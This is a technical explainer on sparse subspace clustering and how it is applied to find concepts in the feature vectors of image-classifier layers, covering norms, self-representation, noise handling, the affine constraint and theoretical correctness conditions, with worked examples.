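# Sparse self-representation for finding concepts in neural network feature vectors

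## Feature vectors, subspaces and what is meant by a concept

Sparse self-representation is a technique for sorting a large collection of vectors (lists of numbers) into groups. It writes each vector as a weighted sum of a few others from the collection and treats a large weight as a sign that two vectors belong together. The technique comes from computer vision, where Elhamifar and Vidal (2012), in *Sparse Subspace Clustering*, used it to separate moving objects in video and to sort photographs of faces by person. Vielhaben, Blücher and Strodthoff (2022), in *Sparse Subspace Clustering for Concept Discovery (SSCCD)*, applied it to the internal activations of image-recognition networks. They hoped that each group would correspond to a concept the network had learned, such as a wheel or a window.

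Their work belongs to explainable artificial intelligence, the study of why trained models produce their outputs. Many tools in that field produce heatmaps, which mark the pixels that most affected the classification of a single image. A heatmap of a police van may highlight the tyres, but it doesn't show whether tyres matter for police vans in general, or whether tyres on a tow truck produce the same activity inside the network. To find out, a user has to look through many heatmaps and guess what they have in common, which Vielhaben and colleagues warn invites confirmation bias. Concept methods look for these shared patterns directly in the network's activations.

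### From an image to a set of vectors

A convolutional neural network passes an image through a series of layers. A convolutional layer slides a set of small filters across its input. Each filter produces one number at every position, which is large where the local pattern resembles the one the filter was trained to detect and small or zero elsewhere. The numbers from one filter form a channel. A layer with F channels on a grid of H rows and W columns outputs an H × W × F block of numbers, called its feature map.

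The last convolutional layers of VGG16, a much-studied image classifier from 2014, each output a block of 14 by 14 by 512 activations, or 100,352 numbers per image. Each of the 512 channels is a 14 by 14 map of where one filter responded. A feature vector, written φ, is the list of all 512 activations at one of the 196 grid positions. Neighbouring positions are 16 pixels apart in the 224 by 224 input image, but each vector depends on a much wider patch because earlier layers have already mixed in the surroundings.

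The analysis then pools the vectors from all the images and ignores where each one came from. A hundred images give 19,600 vectors. Vectors from different places are directly comparable because the layer applies the same filters everywhere. Channel 37, for example, measures the same pattern in the top left corner as in the bottom right. Pooling also suits the purpose, since a wheel is the same concept wherever it appears in the photograph. Vielhaben and colleagues require that the definition of a concept not refer to location, but that the method still let a user find the concept on an image afterwards. Recording each vector's grid position is enough for that.

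The drawback is that the pool does not record where each vector came from in the image. Shuffling an image's 196 vectors would leave the pool unchanged, so a relation such as "wheels below windows" is kept only where the patch behind a single vector covers both.

Pooling of this kind is common. *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier concept method that turns n images with S locations each into a table with n·S rows and one column per channel. Work on self-representation usually transposes the table, so that each feature vector is a column of a matrix Φ.

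### Linear combinations, subspaces and norms

A linear combination of vectors is the sum of those vectors after each is multiplied by a number, called its weight. For example, in a layer with only three channels, the vectors (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 0) with weights 2 and 3 combine to (2, 3, 2). The span of a set of vectors is the set of all their linear combinations. The span of these two vectors consists of all vectors whose first and third entries are equal, which is a plane through the origin, (0, 0, 0).

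A subspace is the span of some set of vectors. Its dimension is the smallest number of vectors that span it, so a line has dimension one and a plane has dimension two. A spanning set of that size is called a basis. Adding (2, 3, 2) to the pair above does not change the span, because that vector already lies in the plane. Adding (1, 0, 0) extends the span to the whole three-dimensional space. The same rules apply with 512 channels, where a subspace can have any dimension up to 512.

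Subspaces describe activations fairly well. If a faint wheel and a sharp wheel activate the same channels in the same proportions but at different strengths, their feature vectors lie on one line through the origin. If the pattern varies in two independent ways, they lie on a plane. But many layers replace negative outputs with zero, so their feature vectors lie only in the part of a subspace where no entry is negative.

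Saying that vectors lie in a shared subspace is informative only when they far outnumber its dimensions, as when a thousand vectors lie in a three-dimensional subspace, because any ten vectors lie in some subspace of dimension ten or less. For real activations, "in" always means "close to".

Norms measure the size of a vector. The l2 norm is the vector's ordinary length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The l1 norm is the sum of the absolute values of the entries. For (3, −4), the l2 norm is 5 and the l1 norm is 7. Elhamifar and Vidal treat both as cases of one formula, (|c₁|^q + … + |c_N|^q)^(1/q), with q = 2 for the l2 norm and q = 1 for the l1 norm.

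The choice of norm affects which vector is the smallest one that meets some condition. For example, among all pairs of weights (a, b) with a + 2b = 2, the pair with the smallest l2 norm is (0.4, 0.8), which uses both weights, while the pair with the smallest l1 norm is (0, 1), which uses only one. In general, minimising the l1 norm tends to produce sparse vectors, which have many zeros, while minimising the l2 norm tends to spread small amounts over many entries.

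### What counts as a concept

Researchers do not agree on how to define a concept. Kůr and colleagues define it as a function that gives each input a score between 0 and 1. For example, "wheels" is the function that gives high scores to pictures containing wheels. *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models* (2026) defines a concept as the set of possible outcomes of a random variable. Under that definition, profession is a concept and "teacher" is only one of its values.

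Both definitions start from a property of the input, whereas the literature on self-representation starts from the network's activations. *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)* (Vielhaben, Blücher and Strodthoff, 2023) defines a concept as a linear subspace of the F-dimensional feature space, spanned by a set of basis vectors. Different concepts may have different dimensions. A concept in this sense is a recurring structure in the activations that the network may use. Nobody specifies concepts such as wheels or windows in advance. The method returns groups of vectors, and a person names a group only after looking at the image regions its vectors came from.

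The groups need not match human categories, and Vielhaben and colleagues state in their 2022 work that matching them was not the main goal. For pictures of police vans from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, they found separate groups for windows and livery in VGG16, but a single group covering both in ResNet50, another standard classifier. Neither grouping is wrong if the aim is to describe the network. However, this aim makes errors harder to spot, because an odd-looking group could reflect either a real peculiarity of the network or a failure of the clustering.

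The words "may use" matter because finding a structure in a layer does not show that the output depends on it. In the police van pictures, for example, street and buildings formed their own groups, as one would expect if they recur in the photographs, but they contributed little to the classification.

### One direction or several

The simplest idea is that each concept has its own channel. More generally, a concept can be a direction, which is a fixed mixture of channels. Most concept methods before 2022 worked with directions. Vielhaben and colleagues order the options from least to most general: single channels, orthogonal directions, directions at any angle, and subspaces of several dimensions.

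A concept may need several dimensions because its instances vary. Basketball shirts, for example, come in many colours. Suppose three channels respond to folds in cloth, to red and to blue. A red shirt might give (2, 3, 0) and a blue one (2, 0, 3). These vectors are about 72 degrees apart, so even the best single direction, midway between them, is about 36 degrees from each. The plane they span contains both vectors and those of shirts that mix the two colours, such as (2, 1.5, 1.5), but not the vector of a red wall without folds, (0, 3, 0). In real basketball photographs, Vielhaben and colleagues observed that a method restricted to single directions split the shirts across separate concepts.

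Some concepts cannot be captured by a single direction. *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations* (2025) describes a small network in which the hues of vivid colours form a circle within a two-dimensional subspace. Any single direction separates two opposite hues but confuses others. The network was designed to confine vivid colours to those two dimensions, so the example shows that such a layout can work, but not how often it arises without being imposed.

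Measurements on pretrained vision models suggest that a few dimensions are often enough to represent a concept. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) reports that one or two principal components, the directions along which data vary most, typically capture at least 95 percent of a factor's variance. Object size, with six possible values, needed one dimension, and vertical position, with ten, needed four. Discrete concepts needed more, perhaps because they combine several simpler attributes. The study measured labelled factors in embeddings, so its result makes low-dimensional concepts plausible but doesn't show that an unsupervised method would find them among pooled feature vectors.

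The position of a subspace may matter as much as its number of dimensions. A linear subspace must pass through the origin, while an affine subspace is a linear one shifted by a fixed offset. *MAxBench* (Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) compared ten ways of locating concepts such as animals or days of the week in four language models. It tested each method by moving the model's activations towards the region the method found and checking whether the output turned to the concept. Affine subspaces steered the output more reliably than single directions or linear subspaces, and they covered more of each concept's instances. Much of the advantage came from the offset, and the choice of directions mattered less.

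That is a reason to be cautious about crediting the extra dimensions alone, though steering a language model is quite different from grouping image activations. A linear subspace can accommodate an offset by adding one dimension, since a plane that misses the origin still lies inside a three-dimensional subspace. But the larger subspace also contains vectors unrelated to the concept.

Flatness is also an assumption. Vielhaben and colleagues justify it for the last hidden layer of a classifier because only linear operations follow that layer, so the rest of the network could not use a curved boundary between concepts. They concede that curved structures might describe earlier layers better.

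### Many subspaces at once, and the trouble with distance

If each concept is a subspace, then the pooled vectors lie in a union of subspaces, with some near one and some near another. Elhamifar and Vidal based this model on data such as photographs of several people under changing light, where each person's images lie close to a low-dimensional subspace. The union of two different planes is not a subspace. For example, (0, 1, 0) lies in the plane where the third entry is zero and (0, 0, 1) lies in the plane where the second entry is zero, but their sum (0, 1, 1) lies in neither. Fitting a single subspace to all the data would return the whole space and lose the groups.

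The task is to find the number of subspaces, their dimensions, a basis for each, and which vectors belong to which subspace. Once the groups of vectors are known, a standard calculation fits a subspace to each group, and once the subspaces are known, each vector can be assigned to the nearest one. Elhamifar and Vidal note that algorithms that alternate between these two steps generally require the number and dimensions of the subspaces beforehand and depend heavily on the starting guess.

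The picture also assumes that each vector belongs to a single subspace. A patch that shows half a wheel and half a street may well produce a vector that is roughly the sum of two patterns and lies in neither subspace.

Ordinary clustering algorithms go by distance. The best known, k-means, places k centres among the data, assigns every vector to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats. This works when groups are compact clouds. A plane is not a cloud: vectors can spread over it in any fashion, with no centre to gather round. Take the same two planes, which cross along the first axis, and four vectors:

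- p = (9, 1, 0), q = (1, 9, 0) and s = (5, 5, 0) lie in the plane where the third entry is zero.
- r = (9, 0, 1) lies in the plane where the second entry is zero.

The points p and q share a plane but are about 11.3 apart, while p and r are only about 1.4 apart even though they do not share a plane. Comparing angles does not help, since p and q are 77 degrees apart and p and r only 9. Any method that groups near neighbours will put p with r.

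No algorithm can avoid some of this difficulty. Alaluusua, Avrachenkov and colleagues (2025) studied the smallest case in *Consistent line clustering using geometric hypergraphs*, with two lines that cross in a plane and random noise added to each point. They proved that for N points spread evenly along the lines, no procedure can label every point correctly unless the noise shrinks faster than 1/N, even if the procedure knows both lines in advance. This is because with more points, more of them lie close to the crossing, where a little noise can move a point from one line to the other. If the noise tends to zero more slowly, a procedure can still label almost all the points correctly.

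Alaluusua and colleagues also explain why comparing points two at a time is the wrong kind of test. Any two points lie on some line, so it takes at least three points that line up to give evidence of a shared line. Similarly, any two vectors lie in some plane through the origin, so evidence of a shared plane requires at least a third vector in it.

The four vectors above contain such a coincidence, p = 2s − q. Both q and s lie in p's plane and together reproduce p exactly, although they are much farther from p than r is. No multiple of r can reproduce p, because r's second coordinate is 0 and p's is 1. So the way vectors reconstruct one another might reveal groups that can't be found from their distances. But in a pool of thousands of vectors, p has infinitely many reconstructions, and some of them use vectors from the other plane.

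## 2009 to 2013: writing each vector as a sparse combination of the others

Elhamifar and Vidal chose among these many reconstructions by looking for one that uses very few vectors. They presented the idea at a computer-vision conference in 2009, with tests on 167 video sequences, and developed it in detail in their 2012 paper. The method groups the vectors with a standard clustering algorithm, so it differs from other methods mostly in how it computes the weights.

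### The equation and its zero diagonal

With the n pooled feature vectors as the columns of Φ, self-representation looks for a list of n weights c_j for each vector φ_j such that

φ_j = Φc_j, with c_jj = 0.

The product Φc_j is the linear combination of the columns of Φ with the weights in c_j. If the columns are the vectors p, q, r and s from the previous section, in that order, the reconstruction p = 2s − q has the weights (0, −1, 0, 2). The weight lists for all n vectors form the columns of the n by n coefficient matrix C, which has zeros on its diagonal. The n equations can then be written as Φ = ΦC.

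The zeros on the diagonal of C prevent each vector from being represented by itself. Without them, every vector could have weight 1 on itself and 0 on everything else. C would then be the identity matrix, which satisfies the equation perfectly but contains no information about how the vectors relate to one another. Requiring sparse weights would not exclude this solution, because any nonzero vector needs at least one nonzero weight and the identity matrix uses only one. Minimizing the l1 norm would not exclude it either if all vectors have length 1. A combination of such vectors can't be longer than the sum of the absolute weights, so the weights that reproduce any vector have an l1 norm of at least 1, and each column of the identity matrix has an l1 norm of exactly 1.

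Not every related method needs this condition. *Is an Affine Constraint Needed for Affine Subspace Clustering?* (You, Li and colleagues, 2020) describes a variant that minimises the squared l2 norm and leaves the diagonal free. When there are more vectors than channels, spreading the weight across many vectors gives a lower squared l2 norm than the identity matrix does.

Self-representation is unusual in using the data themselves as building blocks. Dyer, Goldstein and colleagues (2015), in *Self-Expressive Decompositions for Matrix Approximation and Clustering*, contrast it with methods that learn a small set of new basis vectors and describe all the data with those. A learned basis is compact, but its vectors often combine components from different subspaces. In self-representation, each weight connects two data vectors, which for feature vectors correspond to two image patches that a person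 can look at. The drawback is the size of the weight matrix C, which has about 384 million entries for the 19,600 vectors that VGG16 produces from a hundred images.

### Why an exact solution is no evidence

In a large pool, every vector can be reconstructed exactly whether or not the data have structure. Any 512 linearly independent vectors span the whole space of 512 channels, so every vector in that space is an exact combination of them. A pool of 19,600 random vectors would therefore satisfy Φ = ΦC just as exactly as a pool of real activations.

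Writing one feature vector as a weighted sum of the others gives 512 equations, one per channel, in 19,599 unknown weights. If a solution exists, its weights can be changed in at least 19,087 independent ways without changing the sum.

If there are only twenty random vectors with 512 entries each, none of them is a combination of the other nineteen, so an exact reconstruction would be surprising. But the video data that Elhamifar and Vidal used had more vectors than coordinates. Their two-motion videos averaged 266 tracked points and 30 frames, and each point gave a vector with two coordinates per frame, or about 60 in total.

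In one experiment, Elhamifar and Vidal generated synthetic data from three four-dimensional subspaces of a 50-dimensional space, chosen so that together they spanned only eight dimensions. Each subspace lay inside the span of the other two, so every vector could be reconstructed exactly using only vectors from the wrong subspaces. The existence of an exact reconstruction therefore could not show which subspace a vector belonged to. But when the subspaces were far enough apart and held enough vectors, minimising the l1 norm still put all the weight on vectors from the right subspace, so the weights could identify the groups.

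The useful information in a reconstruction is how few vectors it needs and which ones. A random vector in a 512-dimensional space generally needs 512 others, but a vector in a d-dimensional subspace needs only about d others from that subspace. For example, if φ_j lies in a three-dimensional subspace, three others from that subspace are enough, as long as those three don't lie in a common plane. Three vectors from elsewhere also span a three-dimensional subspace, but φ_j would lie in it only by coincidence. A sparse solution should therefore use only vectors from the same subspace as φ_j.

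Sparsity alone doesn't determine which vectors are used to reproduce φ_j. If φ_j lies in a plane with a hundred other vectors, no two of them on the same line, then any of the 4,950 possible pairs can be combined to give φ_j exactly. All these pairs come from the right plane, but they would connect φ_j to quite different neighbours.

### From counting weights to adding them up

The most direct measure of sparsity is the number of nonzero weights. Researchers call it the l0 norm, by analogy with l1 and l2, although it isn't a true norm. Minimising it is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently in general. A single vector in the VGG16 pool has about 1.25 trillion possible sets of three helpers to check, and for sets of ten the number has 37 digits.

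Elhamifar and Vidal therefore minimise the l1 norm of the weights instead:

minimise |c_1j| + … + |c_nj| subject to φ_j = Φc_j and c_jj = 0.

This problem is convex. If two sets of weights both satisfy the equation, so does any blend of them, and the blend's objective value is never higher than the same blend of their two objective values. An algorithm that keeps reducing the objective therefore can't get stuck at a solution that is only the best in its neighbourhood, and it needs no starting guess. It also doesn't require the number of subspaces or their dimensions as input. Each vector's problem is separate, so a computer can solve them one at a time.

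Replacing the l0 norm with the l1 norm can change which vectors are chosen, though. The l0 norm counts the vectors used, while the l1 norm adds up the absolute values of their weights. Take p = (9, 1, 0), q = (1, 9, 0) and s = (5, 5, 0) again, with r = (9, 0, 1) from the other plane, and add r′ = (9, 0, −1), which lies in the same plane as r. The sparsest reconstruction of p is still 2s − q, which uses two vectors, both from the right plane, and has an l1 norm of 3. But p also equals (4/9)r + (4/9)r′ + (1/5)s, because the third coordinates of r and r′ cancel. This reconstruction uses three vectors, two of them from the wrong plane, but minimising the l1 norm selects it because its l1 norm is only about 1.09.

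The l1 solution fails here because p has no close neighbour in its own plane. If the pool also contains (10, 1, 0), then p has a reconstruction from its own plane with an l1 norm of about 0.91, and the l1 solution is correct again. Distance therefore still matters. The weights can be small when the vectors used point in nearly the same direction as the target, or nearly the opposite one, and minimizing the l1 norm tends to select such vectors among all the sets that reproduce the target.

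*Beyond Linear Subspace Clustering*, a survey by Abdolali and Gillis (2021), describes different guarantees for the l0 and l1 penalties. For data without noise, the l0 guarantee covers every arrangement of distinct subspaces. The l1 guarantees, which researchers worked out between 2010 and 2015, depend on how far apart the subspaces are and how well the vectors spread within them.

### Three lines in a plane

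A small example shows why the choice of norm matters. Three lines pass through the origin of a plane at 0, 60 and 120 degrees, and each contains two opposite unit vectors. The six vectors point at 0, 60, 120, 180, 240 and 300 degrees. The task is to reconstruct y = (1, 0), the vector at 0 degrees, from the other five.

The only other vector on the same line as y = (1, 0) is (−1, 0). Giving it a weight of −1 reproduces y, and the l1 norm of the weights is 1. The vectors at 60 and 300 degrees, one from each of the other two lines, are roughly (0.5, 0.87) and (0.5, −0.87). Their sum is exactly y, so a weight of 1 on each also reproduces y, but with an l1 norm of 2.

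Solutions can also mix the two routes. Suppose the opposite vector supplies a share t of y and the other lines supply the remaining 1 − t. The l1 norm is then t + 2(1 − t) = 2 − t, which falls until t reaches 1. Beyond 1, the other lines have to cancel the surplus, which increases the norm. The l1 solution therefore puts all its weight on the line that contains y.

The l2 norm gives a different result. For a given t, the sum of squares is smallest when the other lines' share is divided equally among their four vectors, with weights of size (1 − t)/2. The sum is then t² + (1 − t)², which is smallest at t = 1/2. This puts −1/2 on the opposite vector, +1/4 on the vectors at 60 and 300 degrees, and −1/4 on those at 120 and 240 degrees, so two thirds of the total absolute weight falls on the wrong lines.

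Minimising the l∞ norm, which is the largest absolute weight, spreads the weights even more evenly and gives all five vectors a weight of size 1/3. The table compares the four solutions.

| Reconstruction of y | Nonzero weights (l0) | l1 norm | l2 norm | l∞ norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 on the opposite vector | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 on each of the vectors at 60 and 300 degrees | 2 | 2 | 1.41 | 1 |
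| −1/2 on the opposite vector, ±1/4 on the other four | 5 | 1.5 | 0.71 | 0.5 |
| ±1/3 on all five vectors | 5 | 1.67 | 0.75 | 0.33 |

All four reconstructions are exact, so reconstruction error can't be used to choose between them. Only the first row identifies the right line. Elhamifar and Vidal showed the same pattern with three subspaces of three-dimensional space and ten vectors in each. The solution became sparser as they moved from the l∞ norm to l2 and then to l1. The l1 solution used just two other vectors, both from the correct subspace.

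The l2 norm also gives the correct solution if one of the two other lines is removed. The vectors on the remaining line can't supply any part of y, because their only combination that lies on y's line is the zero vector. Putting weight on them would only increase the l2 norm. The difficulty comes from having three lines in a two-dimensional space. The same difficulty can arise in a pool of feature vectors if it contains many concepts whose dimensions add up to more than the number of channels.

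The l1 result also depends on the angle between the lines. If the other two lines lie at an angle θ on either side of y, the combination of their vectors that gives y has an l1 norm of 1/cos θ. This is 2 at 60 degrees but only about 1.015 at 10 degrees. The correct combination has an l1 norm of 1 in this example because the data include a vector exactly opposite y. Real data rarely include one, and without it the norm of the correct combination can easily exceed 1.015, in which case l1 minimization chooses the wrong lines.

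### Noise and damaged entries

Real feature vectors lie only near a subspace, so the equation should not be required to hold exactly. A vector slightly off a three-dimensional subspace is no longer a combination of three others. Reproducing it exactly, including its noise, may take as many as 512 vectors, which is too many to reveal the subspace.

Elhamifar and Vidal's remedy is to allow an error and charge for it. For each vector, the method now minimises

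‖c_j‖₁ + (γ/2)‖φ_j − Φc_j‖₂², with c_jj = 0.

The first term is the l1 norm of the weights and the second is the squared length of the reconstruction error. Statisticians know this form as the lasso. Increasing γ puts more emphasis on a close fit and less on keeping the weights few and small. Dyer and colleagues write the problem slightly differently, with a fixed limit on the total error instead of a penalty.

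The error term has to absorb both the noise in φ_j and the noise in the vectors used to reconstruct it, multiplied by their weights. In p = 2s − q, for example, any error in s counts double. So besides sparsity, small weights have the advantage of not amplifying noise. Elhamifar and Vidal state that under broad conditions the absolute weights sum to no more than the square root of the subspace's dimension.

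If γ is too small, the best solution sets every weight to zero. Starting from zero weights, giving φ_i a tiny weight of size ε in the combination for φ_j raises the l1 term by ε. It lowers the error term by about γε|φ_iᵀφ_j|, where φ_iᵀφ_j is the inner product, the sum of the products of corresponding entries. The total therefore falls only if γ|φ_iᵀφ_j| is greater than 1. Each vector has its own threshold for γ, equal to 1 divided by its largest absolute inner product with any other vector.

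The limit for the whole collection depends on each vector's largest absolute inner product with any other vector. Let μ be the smallest of these values. Elhamifar and Vidal prove that if γ is at most 1/μ, at least one vector gets all-zero weights. If that vector doesn't help to reconstruct any other vector either, nothing links it to a group. They therefore set γ = α/μ with α greater than 1. One vector nearly at right angles to all the others can make μ very small and so raise γ for the rest.

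In the three-lines example, μ is 1. When γ is above 1, the solution puts a weight of −(1 − 1/γ) on the opposite vector and none on the other lines. This weight is −0.5 at γ = 2 and about −0.999 at γ = 800. Both settings select the right line, but the penalty shrinks the weight, so its size partly depends on γ. Setting γ above 1/μ ensures only that every vector has some helper, not that the helper is a good one.

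Elhamifar and Vidal used α = 800 in all their experiments on separating motions in video. Given the number of motions, their complete method assigned 2.18 percent of tracked points to the wrong motion on average across the 155 sequences of the Hopkins 155 benchmark. The closest competitor, which favours low-rank weight matrices and adds a clean-up step, averaged 2.56 percent. The competitor did slightly better on the 35 sequences with three motions, with an error of 4.03 percent against 4.40 percent.

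Some errors are large but affect only a few entries. A shadow across a face changes some pixels drastically and leaves the rest alone, and a faulty tracker can misplace a point in a few frames. The squared error handles this badly, since an error ten times as large costs a hundred times as much, and the weights become distorted in an attempt to reduce it. Elhamifar and Vidal add a separate error vector e_j and penalise its l1 norm, which makes a few large errors affordable. The full program is

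minimise ‖C‖₁ + γ_e‖E‖₁ + (γ/2)‖Z‖_F² subject to Φ = ΦC + E + Z, with a zero diagonal in C.

Here ‖C‖₁ and ‖E‖₁ are the sums of the absolute values of the entries in C and E. E holds the sparse errors, Z holds the ordinary noise, and ‖Z‖_F² is the sum of Z's squared entries. The weight γ_e also has a lower limit, which is 1 divided by the second-largest l1 norm among the data vectors, because a coefficient of 1 in C can't remove more error than the l1 norm of the vector it multiplies. Elhamifar and Vidal used E without Z for photographs of faces, with γ_e at 20 times its lower limit, and Z without E for motion.

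It is less clear that feature vectors need E. The network computes each vector without losing or misplacing entries. A shadow in the photograph passes through many filters before it reaches a late layer, so it could change many channels moderately rather than a few severely.

### Vector length and the affine constraint

Minimizing the l1 norm favors long vectors, because a vector ten times as long needs only a tenth of the weight to make the same contribution. If the vectors at 60 and 300 degrees in the three-lines example had length 3, the l1 norm of their weights would be 2/3 instead of 2, and the l1 solution would switch to these vectors from the wrong lines. In a pool of feature vectors, it would favor patches with strong activations when reconstructing all the others.

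Dividing each vector by its l2 norm removes this effect. Elhamifar and Vidal point out that this doesn't change the correct grouping, since every multiple of a vector lies in the same linear subspaces as the vector. But it also discards the strength of the activation. The vector for a patch that barely activates the layer ends up as long as the vector for one that activates it strongly, and any noise in it grows by the same factor.

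The argument for scaling fails when subspaces don't pass through the origin. Points on the line x = 1, for example, end up on an arc of a circle once they all have length 1. Such affine subspaces call for a different change, which is to require that the weights in each column sum to one:

c_1j + … + c_nj = 1.

Combinations whose weights sum to 1 stay in the same affine subspace as the original points. For example, the points (1, 0) and (1, 1), with weights −2 and 3, give (1, 3), which is on the same line. Li, You and Vidal (2018), in *On Geometric Analysis of Affine Sparse Subspace Clustering*, show that this constraint is equivalent to appending a 1 to every vector and running the ordinary method. The offset adds a dimension, so a sparse solution may need d + 1 other vectors instead of d.

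Elhamifar and Vidal motivate the constraint that the weights sum to one with the parallel lines x = −1 and x = 1. Each line spans the whole plane, so the two are indistinguishable without the constraint. When a point is reproduced under the constraint, the weights on the other line must sum to zero for the first coordinate to come out right, but they need not all be zero. Suppose the point is (1, 3) and the only other points on its line are (1, 0) and (1, 1). Reproducing it from those two takes weights of −2 and 3, whose absolute values sum to 5. The combination (1, 1) + (−1, 2) − (−1, 0) gives the same point with a sum of only 3, but it uses points from the other line.

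If the line x = 1 also contains (1, 2) and (1, 4), the problem disappears. Half of each gives (1, 3), and the absolute values of the weights add up to 1, the lowest possible total for weights that sum to one. Any solution that uses points from the wrong line needs a negative weight, which raises that total above 1. Li and colleagues find more generally that the conditions for a correct solution are much weaker for points in the interior of their group than for those at its outer corners.

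They also found that when the weights are all nonnegative and sum to one, minimising their l1 norm no longer favours sparse solutions, because the norm equals 1 however many vectors are used. The solution may then use many vectors from the correct subspace, which can help with grouping by linking more members of the group to one another.

How much the constraint matters in practice depends largely on the number of dimensions. Chong You and colleagues analysed k affine subspaces placed at random in a space with F dimensions. Without the constraint, solutions are correct with probability one if F is at least the sum of the subspaces' dimensions plus k. With the constraint, F can be one lower. By this count, 512 channels are enough for 102 four-dimensional affine concepts without the constraint. In a test with five four-dimensional subspaces, the version based on the squared l2 norm failed as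 soon as F dropped below the predicted values, 25 without the constraint and 24 with it. The l1 version still gave correct solutions in considerably smaller spaces.

Chong You and colleagues saw a similar pattern in real data. The constraint made almost no difference for handwritten digits described by 500 numbers each, or for photographs of objects with 1,024 pixels. The constraint began to matter when they shrank the photographs to as little as 2 by 2 pixels. It also consistently improved results on Hopkins 155 videos with three motions, where the vectors had between 30 and 122 coordinates.

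That last result doesn't fit the formula very well. The formula requires only 12 coordinates for three motions of dimension three, and every video had at least 30. The mismatch is probably because motions in the same video are not placed at random. Elhamifar and Vidal found that the smallest angle between the subspaces of two motions in a video was always below 10 degrees. Concepts in a network layer are not placed at random either, so having 512 channels suggests, but doesn't guarantee, that the constraint will matter little.

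The constraint also makes large problems harder to solve. According to You and colleagues, solvers that could enforce it in 2020 handled about 10,000 vectors, while an algorithm without it had handled a million. A hundred images in VGG16 already produce nearly 20,000 vectors.

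## 2010 to 2015: when the chosen vectors come from the same subspace

A representation is subspace-preserving if all its nonzero weights fall on vectors from the same subspace as the vector it reproduces. Minimising the l1 norm gave such a representation in only some of the examples so far. From 2010 onwards, researchers worked out under what conditions it does.

The older theory of sparse solutions was little help because it covers when an algorithm finds the single sparsest solution, and its usual conditions rule out nearly parallel vectors. As *Scalable Sparse Subspace Clustering by Orthogonal Matching Pursuit* (2015) points out, two vectors in one subspace may be arbitrarily close, and the sparsest solution is not unique. For example, two patches of the same road could easily give almost identical feature vectors. You and Vidal (2015), in *Subspace-Sparse Representation*, therefore count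 a solution as correct if it identifies the subspace, regardless of which vectors in that subspace it uses.

### Independent subspaces

Subspaces are independent if their dimensions add up to the dimension of their joint span. Two different lines in a plane are independent, but three are not, because their dimensions add up to three and their joint span has only two dimensions. If subspaces are independent, each one shares only the zero vector with the joint span of the others.

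Elhamifar and Vidal proved that with independent subspaces, minimising any lq norm with finite q gives a subspace-preserving representation of every vector. Suppose the best solution for a vector y in subspace S gives some weight to vectors from other subspaces. Then y is the sum of a part built from vectors in S and a part built from the others. The second part equals y minus the first, so it lies in S. It also lies in the joint span of the other subspaces, so it must be zero because the subspaces are independent. Deleting the weights on vectors outside S therefore leaves the sum unchanged and lowers the norm, which contradicts the assumption that the solution was best. The l∞ norm is an exception because it depends only on the largest weight, so deleting smaller ones may not lower it.

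The theorem's only assumption about how the vectors are distributed is that the helpers from S span S. It also requires the subspaces to be independent, so a layer with 512 channels has room for at most 128 four-dimensional concepts. As with two lines in a plane, the l2 norm works here just as well as l1.

### Disjoint subspaces and the cost of a vector

Subspaces are disjoint if each pair meets only at the origin. This is weaker than independence, and the three lines in a plane satisfy it. A vector in one subspace can also be a combination of vectors from several others, so the vectors chosen depend on which combination's coefficients have the smallest l1 norm.

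Elhamifar and Vidal proved that l1 minimisation gives subspace-preserving representations for all vectors in a subspace S if and only if, for every nonzero x in both S and the joint span of the other subspaces, the minimum l1 norm of the weights that reproduce x is smaller using data vectors from S than using data vectors from the other subspaces.

The proof again splits a supposed best solution into an inside part and an outside part. The outside part lies in the overlap, so inside vectors can reproduce it with coefficients of smaller l1 norm, and swapping them in lowers the total. Conversely, if the smallest l1 norm for some x in the overlap is no larger with outside vectors than with inside ones, then l1 minimisation need not choose only vectors from S when x is the target.

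In one example of failure, y = (1, 0, 0) lies in the plane where the third coordinate is zero, along with (0.1, 0.995, 0) and (0.1, −0.995, 0). Two other vectors, (0.9, 0, 0.436) and (0.9, 0, −0.436), each lie on a separate line outside the plane. All five vectors have length 1, up to rounding. The plane and the two lines are disjoint but not independent, because their dimensions add up to four in a three-dimensional space. The two lines span a second plane, which meets the first along the axis through y.

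Each companion contributes only 0.1 in the direction of y, so each needs a weight of 5, and the l1 norm of the weights is 10. Each outside vector contributes 0.9 and needs a weight of about 0.56, which gives an l1 norm of 1.11. The l1 solution therefore puts all its weight on vectors from the wrong subspaces.

Suppose the plane also contains (0.95, 0.312, 0) and (0.95, −0.312, 0). Weights of about 0.53 on these two vectors reproduce y, so the smallest l1 norm using only vectors in the plane falls to 1.05, and the l1 solution is correct. The added vectors change the result even though the subspaces stay the same. In a pool of feature vectors, an unusual variant of a concept may be in y's original situation, where the other vectors in its subspace all point in other directions.

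The convex hull of the helpers and their negatives is the smallest convex shape that contains them all. The smallest sum of absolute coefficients needed to build x from the helpers equals the factor by which this shape has to grow to reach x. For the two original companions, the shape is a thin rectangle, 1.99 high and 0.2 wide, which has to grow tenfold to reach y.

### A condition on angles

Comparing costs for every vector in an overlap is impractical, so Elhamifar and Vidal also derived a condition in terms of angles. The smallest principal angle between two subspaces is the smallest angle between any vector in one and any vector in the other. Let θ be the smallest such angle between S and any other subspace. For vectors of length 1, l1 minimisation is correct for all of S if

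σ > √d · cos θ.

Here d is the dimension of S, and σ measures how well the best d linearly independent vectors in S cover it. Specifically, σ is the smallest singular value of those vectors, which is the shortest length a combination of them can have when the squared weights add up to 1. It is 1 when the vectors are at right angles to one another and close to 0 when they nearly lie in a smaller subspace.

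The condition comes from bounding the l1 norm of the weights that reproduce x, first using only vectors outside S and then using only vectors in S. A vector outside S has an inner product of at most cos θ with any unit vector in S, so the weights on outside vectors have an l1 norm of at least ‖x‖/cos θ, where ‖x‖ is the length of x. The best d vectors in S reproduce x with weights whose l2 norm is at most ‖x‖/σ. The l1 norm of d numbers is at most √d times their l2 norm, so these weights have an l1 norm of at most √d‖x‖/σ. The condition requires this upper bound to be smaller than the lower bound for outside vectors.

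This condition is hard to meet. The squares of the d singular values add up to the sum of the squared lengths, which is d, so the smallest singular value can't exceed 1. The condition can therefore hold only if cos θ is below 1/√d, so θ must be more than 45 degrees for a plane, 60 degrees for a four-dimensional subspace and about 71 degrees for a nine-dimensional one.

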